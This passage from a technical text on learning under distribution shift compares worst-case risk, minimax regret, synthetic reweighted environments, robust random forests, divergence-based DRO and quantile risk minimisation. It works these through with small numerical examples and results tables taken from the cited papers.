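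The method creates synthetic environments by reweighting the sample according to a predictor's forecasts. For example, one environment might contain only the cases with the lowest 30% of forecasts. These environments differ from the original only by covariate shift. Yang and colleagues prove that if the predictor's error varies across its forecasts, comparing the error below each forecast threshold with the overall error will detect the variation.

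Their penalty multiplies each of these differences by the share of cases below the threshold, squares the result and averages over thresholds. Suppose a predictor's squared error averages 1 in the lower half of its predictions and 3 in the upper half, so its overall risk is 2. If u is the share of cases below a threshold, the weighted difference is −u for thresholds in the lower half and −(1 − u) for those in the upper half. Its square averages 1/12, or about 0.083.

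Training minimises the risk plus λ times the penalty. By the main theorem, this sum equals a worst-case risk over reweightings of the sample, minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. With λ = 1 in the example, the worst reweighting gives the lowest predictions a weight of 0.75 and the highest a weight of 1.25, which raises the risk to 2.167. Subtracting the term, 0.083, gives the penalised risk of 2.083. At λ = 4 the weights run from 0 to 2. For larger λ some weights are negative, so the worst case isn't a real distribution, and the penalised risk is only an upper bound on the worst case over real distributions.

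This guarantee covers only changes in the inputs. If the relation between a cue and the label may also shift, protection depends on recovering g₀. The method recovers g₀ for large λ if, in addition, no predictor with constant error is correlated with ε. This condition generally can't be confirmed from the data, and it can fail when all the variables are jointly normal. In that case the least-squares residual is independent of the inputs, so the least-squares predictor has zero penalty. If this predictor differs from g₀, it also has lower risk than g₀, so the method chooses it for every λ.

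The running example doesn't meet these assumptions, because its label is binary and its forecasts take only a few values, but it still shows the difficulty. Suppose all the data come from a = 0.9. A predictor that uses only S has an expected squared error of 0.1875 whether it forecasts 0.25 or 0.75. One that uses only Z has an error of 0.09 whether it forecasts 0.1 or 0.9. Each predictor's error is constant across its forecasts, so the criterion of lowest risk selects the one that uses Z, which has a risk of 0.73 at a = 0.1. No other analysis of this sample would help, because the sample doesn't show which cue will shift.

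When the assumptions do hold, the method can work well. Yang and colleagues simulated a label Y = 2X₁ + noise and an effect X₂ = 0.5Y + noise, with noise values clustered around two points so that the variables weren't normal. They trained on 2,000 cases with λ = 1,000,000 and repeated the experiment 20 times. The mean squared errors were:

| Test environment | Ordinary training | Synthetic environments |
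|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| Effect of Y on X₂ reversed | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| Effect doubled, noise tripled | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| Effect reversed and doubled | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The causal predictor has an error of about 4.01 in every row. The results were less clear in a nonlinear simulation with a neural network, where the largest error over three shifts fell from 5.01 to 2.30 with the best penalty tested (λ = 5,000), compared with about 1 for the causal predictor. The networks closest to the causal predictor were trained with much smaller penalties (λ = 100 and 500).

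The same paper also reports results on real cells. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, and the test set contained 50 environments in each of which a different gene outside this group was suppressed. The researchers had selected these environments because ordinary least squares did worst in them. They varied the number of interventions in the training data and averaged the worst-case squared error over 20 random draws:

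| Training interventions | Pooled least squares | DRIG | Synthetic environments | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | not applicable | 0.741 | not applicable |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Synthetic environments did much better than DRIG when there were few interventions, but DRIG did better with five or more because it could use the differences between the real environments. Combining the two gave the lowest error in every row where DRIG was available.

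These figures overstate how well the methods would do in practice. For each method, Yang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest error on the test environments, which a modeller couldn't do before deployment. They have no rule for choosing λ from the training data. When the training data contained no interventions, the chosen λ was in every draw the largest value tried, so a larger one might have done better.

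## Is worst-case risk the right thing to minimise?

Protecting against a shift increases risk if the shift doesn't happen. In the running example, ignoring the shifting cue Z raises the Brier risk at a = 0.9 from 0.080 to 0.1875 and lowers it at a = 0.1 from 0.591 to 0.1875.

### When the price is worth paying

Suppose the modeller expects a to be either 0.9 or 0.1 and can put a probability on each. The expected Brier risks are:

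| Chance that a = 0.1 | Trained at a = 0.9 | Uses only S | Trained on a mixture with the same chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.080 | 0.1875 | 0.080 |
| 5% | 0.106 | 0.1875 | 0.104 |
| 10% | 0.131 | 0.1875 | 0.123 |
| 21% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.156 |
| 50% | 0.335 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

If these were the only two predictors, ignoring Z would be worthwhile when the chance of a reversal is above 21%. But a modeller who trusts the probabilities can do better by training on the matching mixture. Risk is linear in a, so expected risk depends only on the average value of a that the modeller expects. Ignoring Z minimises expected risk only if that average is exactly 0.5. A minimax modeller doesn't have to believe this, but someone who firmly expects an average of 0.8 would be accepting too much expected risk to guard against the worst case.

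The percentages can also stand for shares of cases over time. If a reversal happens once a year and the modeller notices and replaces the predictor within a month, about 8% of cases fall in the bad period. Training at a = 0.9 and monitoring the results then has a lower average risk than ignoring Z. If nobody learns the true labels until years later, the share of cases in the bad period could be far above 21%.

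### How noise can decide the maximum

A more basic objection is that one environment with unpredictable labels can determine the worst-case risk. Suppose one of a hundred hospitals records diagnoses so badly that its labels are fair coin flips. No predictor has a Brier risk below 0.25 there, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is minimax-optimal across all hundred, even if good forecasts are possible at the other 99. If the bad hospital sees the same kinds of patients as the rest, no other predictor is minimax-optimal.

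Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for squared error on a numeric label in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. They assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every environment. The lowest possible error in each environment is its noise variance, which its own regression function attains. In any other environment, the error of the noisiest environment's regression function is that other environment's noise variance plus the mean squared difference between the two regression functions. If this error never exceeds the highest noise variance, minimising the maximum error means fitting the noisiest environment.

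For example, let the noise variances be 10 and 1, and let the two regression functions differ by 8 in mean square:

| Predictor | Error in the noisy environment | Error in the quiet environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the noisy environment | 10 | 9 |
| Halfway between the two | 12 | 3 |
| Fits the quiet environment | 18 | 1 |

The minimax choice is the first row. Moving halfway would cut the error in the quiet environment from 9 to 3 but raise the maximum from 10 to 12.

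Freni and colleagues compare squared error with two criteria that subtract a baseline. Negative reward subtracts the error of always predicting zero, and regret subtracts the error of the best permitted predictor. In this example, minimising worst-case regret selects the halfway predictor, which has a regret of 2 in both environments. Changing the noise variances doesn't change that choice.

As with risk, mixing environments never raises a predictor's maximum regret or negative reward. If the input distribution is fixed, these maximums also bound regret and negative reward in any new environment whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones, however noisy that environment is. Squared error can exceed its training maximum there, because the new environment may be noisier than any in training.

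### Maximum risk with random forests

A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts one number in each. Freni and colleagues grow the trees in the usual way, then recompute the leaf values to minimise the largest error across the environments. This second step is a convex optimisation problem. In a simulation with three environments and 20 repetitions, they also tried recomputing every leaf value at each candidate split:

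| Method | Maximum squared error | Pooled squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 24.88 | 12.82 | 0.08 |
| Leaf values recomputed at the end | 16.75 | 13.65 | 1.03 |
| Leaf values recomputed at every split | 16.54 | 13.75 | 38.56 |

Recomputing the values once at the end lowered the maximum error by a third and raised the pooled error by 6%. When all the environments had the same distribution, the robust and ordinary forests had almost the same maximum error, so using the robust forest did little harm in that case.

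They then predicted house prices in California, treating the 25 largest counties as environments. They divided the counties into five geographical groups, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The largest errors among the five held-out counties were:

| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Minimises maximum error | Minimises maximum negative reward | Minimises maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
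| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 2.295 | 1.452 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.485 | 0.403 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.683 | 0.946 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.004 | 0.839 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 1.063 | 0.546 |

Minimising maximum error gave the best result in four groups, and in three of them the improvement over the ordinary forest was statistically significant. In 200 random choices of five test counties, it beat the ordinary forest 126 times. So the advantage is real but far from certain in any one case. Negative reward did poorly because it pulls predictions towards zero. The table compares methods by maximum error, which the regret version wasn't designed to minimise, so it doesn't settle whether regret is a worse criterion.

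### Minimax regret in a small example

Minimising the maximum regret is the main alternative to minimising the maximum risk. To see how they differ, remove the stable cue from the running example, so that the predictor sees only Z, and let a be either 0.5 or 0.9. If the predictor gives probability q to the label that Z indicates, its Brier risk is

(q − a)² + a(1 − a).

The second term is the Bayes risk, which is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and 0.09 at a = 0.9. The first term is the regret. The two criteria choose different forecasts:

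| Criterion | Forecast q | Risk at a = 0.5 | Risk at a = 0.9 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-case risk | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Minimising worst-case risk means training at a = 0.5, and the resulting predictor ignores the cue. Minimising worst-case regret instead raises risk by 0.04 where the cue is useless and lowers it by 0.12 where the cue is informative.

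With both cues and a between 0.6 and 0.9, minimising worst-case risk means training at a = 0.6, which gives a regret of 0.067 at a = 0.9. Minimising worst-case regret means training at about a = 0.76, which gives a risk of 0.201 at a = 0.6 and 0.100 at a = 0.9, with a regret of 0.019 at both ends. If a can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, however, the problem is symmetric and both criteria lead to the predictor that uses only S. Switching to regret therefore doesn't remove the extra risk of 0.107 when the cue is as likely to mislead as to help.

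### The geometry of regret

Under the Brier score, the regret of a predictor f in environment e is the average of (f(X) − fₑ(X))², where fₑ is the Bayes predictor of e. If the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, this regret is the squared distance between f and fₑ. The minimax-regret predictor is then the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the Bayes predictors, and the worst regret is the squared radius. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9, the centre is 0.7 and the radius is 0.2.

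The simulation by Freni and colleagues has the same geometry. Each environment has one slope for negative inputs and another for positive inputs, so its regression function is a point in the plane. The three points are (−0.5, 4), (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1). The noise is equal in all three environments, so minimising maximum error gives the same predictor as minimising maximum regret. That predictor is (1.25, 2.25), halfway between the first two points. The third point is closer to it than they are, so it has no influence. Pooling the data gives the average of all three points, (1.67, 1.83), which is further from the first point than the minimax predictor is.

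This picture no longer holds when the distribution of inputs shifts, because the measure of distance then differs between environments. Freni and colleagues give an example with three environments, whose regression functions have slopes of 3, −3 and 2. In the two environments with positive slopes, 90% of inputs are positive. In the one with a negative slope, 90% are negative. The best weighted average of the three regression functions always predicts zero and has a maximum squared error of 49. A predictor with a slope of 2.4 for positive inputs and −2.4 for negative ones has a maximum of 18.28. Like the Bayes predictor of a mixture, it is closest to each environment's regression function at the inputs that are common in that environment.

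Under log loss, regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the environment's Bayes predictor to the modeller's. Suppose the adversary draws an environment with fixed weights. The modeller's best reply is to train on the mixture, and the average regret is

Bayes risk of the mixture − average Bayes risk of the environments.

The adversary chooses the environment weights that maximise the information the label gives about which environment it came from, once the inputs are known. If the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, this maximum is the capacity of a channel, with the environment as the message and the observed case as the signal. The minimax-regret predictor is the Bayes predictor for the mixture that achieves this capacity.

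In the example with a = 0.5 or 0.9, the mixture puts 54% of its weight on a = 0.9, so the forecast is 0.715 and the regret is 0.102 in both environments. Under the Brier score, the weights are equal. Minimising worst-case risk would mean maximising only the mixture's Bayes risk, which would put all the weight on a = 0.5.

### Guarantees and limits of minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study prediction from n cases drawn from one training distribution. There are finitely many possible test distributions, each a reweighting of the training distribution with no weight above B. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with the forecast. Agarwal and Zhang prove that, with high probability, the learned predictor's worst regret exceeds the lowest possible worst regret by at most a term of order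 B/√n, leaving out factors for the complexity of the model and the number of test distributions.

If some predictor is nearly optimal in every environment, the predictor learned by minimising worst-case regret will be too. Minimising worst-case risk only guarantees that the risk in every environment is at most about that of the hardest one. With squared error and a convex class of predictors, Agarwal and Zhang improve the regret bound to a constant multiple of the lowest achievable worst-case regret plus a term of order B/n. They also construct a case under the same conditions where the excess risk from minimising worst-case risk shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Label noise affects estimates of risk, but much of it cancels when the modeller compares two predictors on the same cases.

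The solution is computed with the same alternating procedure as group DRO, except that each environment's weight increases according to its regret. This requires a separately trained baseline for each environment. In a small environment, a flexible baseline model may overfit, which makes its error look too low and the regret too high.

Regret can also select the worse compromise, as one of their examples illustrates. With ε set to 0.01 in their numbers, the permitted predictors have these risks:

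| Predictor | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects f₂ over f₃ because its risk is 0.01 lower in environment 1, even though f₃'s risk is 0.50 lower in environment 2. Minimax risk selects f₃, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. The regrets of f₂ and f₃ are large in environment 1 because f₁ is perfect there, even though f₁ is useless in environment 2.

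Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, apply minimax regret to the problem of judging which of two equally likely states is true from signals of unknown quality. Each signal is correct with the same probability π, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Minimising worst-case risk is trivial here because in the worst case π is 0.5 and the signals are uninformative, so the best response is to ignore them, however many there are.

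The minimax-regret forecast uses the signals. With one signal and the Brier score, the adversary chooses π = 0.5 or π = 1 with equal probability, and the forecast gives probability 0.75 to the state the signal indicates. With two signals, the adversary chooses π = 0.5 with probability 59%, and the forecast rises to 0.79 if the signals agree. The second signal reduces the worst-case regret from 0.063 to 0.043.

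As the number of signals n grows, the adversary keeps the problem difficult by moving the informative value of π towards 0.5 at the rate 1/√n. If π = 0.5 + c/√n, the expected number of correct signals exceeds n/2 by c√n. The standard deviation of that number is about √n/2, so the excess stays at about 2c standard deviations however large n is. Che and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret therefore never falls to zero, even with unlimited data.

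If π is fixed above 0.5, the robust forecaster eventually learns the true state, but slowly. Its error shrinks like exp(−C√n) for some constant C, while the error of someone who knows π shrinks exponentially in n. Quadrupling the number of signals only doubles the exponent for the robust forecaster. With enough data, the robust forecaster always draws weaker conclusions than the signals justify.

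### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

The environment set can also defeat the purpose of robust training. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) examines sets containing every distribution within a fixed divergence of the training distribution. The adversary can give any weight to each input-label pair, as long as the weights as a whole stay close enough to 1.

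Under zero–one loss, every mistake counts the same, so the adversary moves weight from correct cases to mistakes. The resulting worst-case error depends only on the training error. Hu and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by training error, except where the worst-case error has already reached 100%.

The running example makes the consequence clear. Train at a = 0.9, and limit the average of (weight − 1)² to δ. If a classifier has training error ε, its worst-case error is ε + √(δε(1 − ε)), up to a maximum of 1:

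| Classifier | Training error | Worst case, δ = 1 | Worst case, δ = 7.1 | Error at a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Z | 10% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows S | 25% | 68% | 100% | 25% |

At δ = 7.1, the set is just large enough to include a = 0.1, where following Z performs very badly. Robust training still produces a predictor that follows Z, because the set also contains distributions in which S is always wrong.

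Classifiers are usually trained with a smoother loss than zero–one loss. Hu and colleagues extend the result to common choices, including logistic loss and cross-entropy. They assume that the divergence is defined by a differentiable function, the modeller can use any classifier, and the training distribution is known exactly. Under these conditions, the robustly trained classifier predicts the same label as the best ordinary classifier at every input that has positive weight in the worst case, though the predicted probabilities may differ.

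For finite data and restricted models, they prove a weaker result. If the robust training objective is stationary at a solution, that solution is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. This result covers real-valued outputs, including binary classification. In regression, where the same loss often applies in training and testing, the steeper loss may provide real robustness, but it also makes the model sensitive to outliers.

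Their remedy is to restrict the adversary with structural assumptions about the shift. Freni and colleagues place this work in the group DRO literature, where the adversary can reweight whole environments but not individual cases. In the running example, if the adversary can change only a, it cannot make S unreliable, so the classifier that follows S has the lowest worst-case risk.

### Controlling risk in most environments

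Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that worst-case training is too cautious because the worst environments rarely occur. They treat the training and test environments as independent draws from one distribution over environments. For a chosen probability α, they minimise the smallest number t for which

P(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

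This is the α-quantile of the risk. It is the median at α = 0.5 and the worst case at α = 1, ignoring environments with probability zero.

If a = 0.9 at 95% of hospitals and a = 0.1 at the rest, a modeller who sets α = 0.9 trains at a = 0.9 and can guarantee a risk of 0.080 at 90% of hospitals. At α = 0.99 the guarantee must also cover some hospitals with a = 0.1, so the modeller ignores Z. Minimising the quantile at α = 0.9 would lead to the same choice even if the risk at the hospitals with a = 0.1 were far higher than 0.591.

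Eastwood and colleagues estimate the α-quantile of risk by fitting a smooth curve to the risks in the training environments. The curve extends beyond the largest of these risks, so minimising the quantile at a high α can be more cautious than minimising the largest training risk. As α approaches 1, training favours predictors with equal risk in every environment. Under further conditions, including a linear model and squared error, the result is the causal predictor.

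On ColoredMNIST, the digit benchmark with misleading colours, the quantile method reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 29.0% for group DRO and 72.1% for a network trained without colour. The quantile method and group DRO both started from a network that had already received some ordinary training. From a random start, the quantile method reached only 53.4%. Risk extrapolation did about as well as the quantile method, reaching 71.6% with the same initial training.

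They also classified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The risks across the test cameras were:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO had a higher maximum risk on the test cameras than ordinary training, which is possible because it minimised the maximum over the training cameras. The quantile method did better than ordinary training even on mean risk, which ordinary training is meant to minimise. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent the distribution, or that the test cameras were harder than the training ones. If the test cameras were harder, the assumption of independent draws from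 one distribution fails in their own benchmark.

### When the worst case is the right target

A modeller who minimises the average or a quantile of risk assumes that chance selects the environment. If a fraudster selects it, an environment that made up 1% of past cases can make up most future ones. The fraudster has reason to choose an environment that a 99% guarantee leaves out.

The modeller also has reason to minimise worst-case risk rather than worst-case regret when facing an opponent who gains whatever the modeller loses. In the small example with only Z, such an opponent chooses a = 0.5. The minimax-regret predictor then has a risk of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for the minimax-risk predictor, and the opponent gains the full 0.29 even though most of it was unavoidable.

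Worst-case risk is also easier to defend when the modeller has no credible distribution over environments. A random sample of five hospitals has a 77% chance of including none of the worst 5%. The modeller needs a sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Few medical datasets cover that many hospitals, and even 59 may not be enough if future hospitals differ systematically from past ones.

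Some decisions also depend on an absolute limit on risk. Suppose a regulator approves a diagnostic model only if its Brier risk is at most 0.15 at every hospital where it may be used. In the running example, the value of the game is 0.1875, so no predictor based on S and Z can qualify. The modeller has to find a better input or exclude some hospitals.
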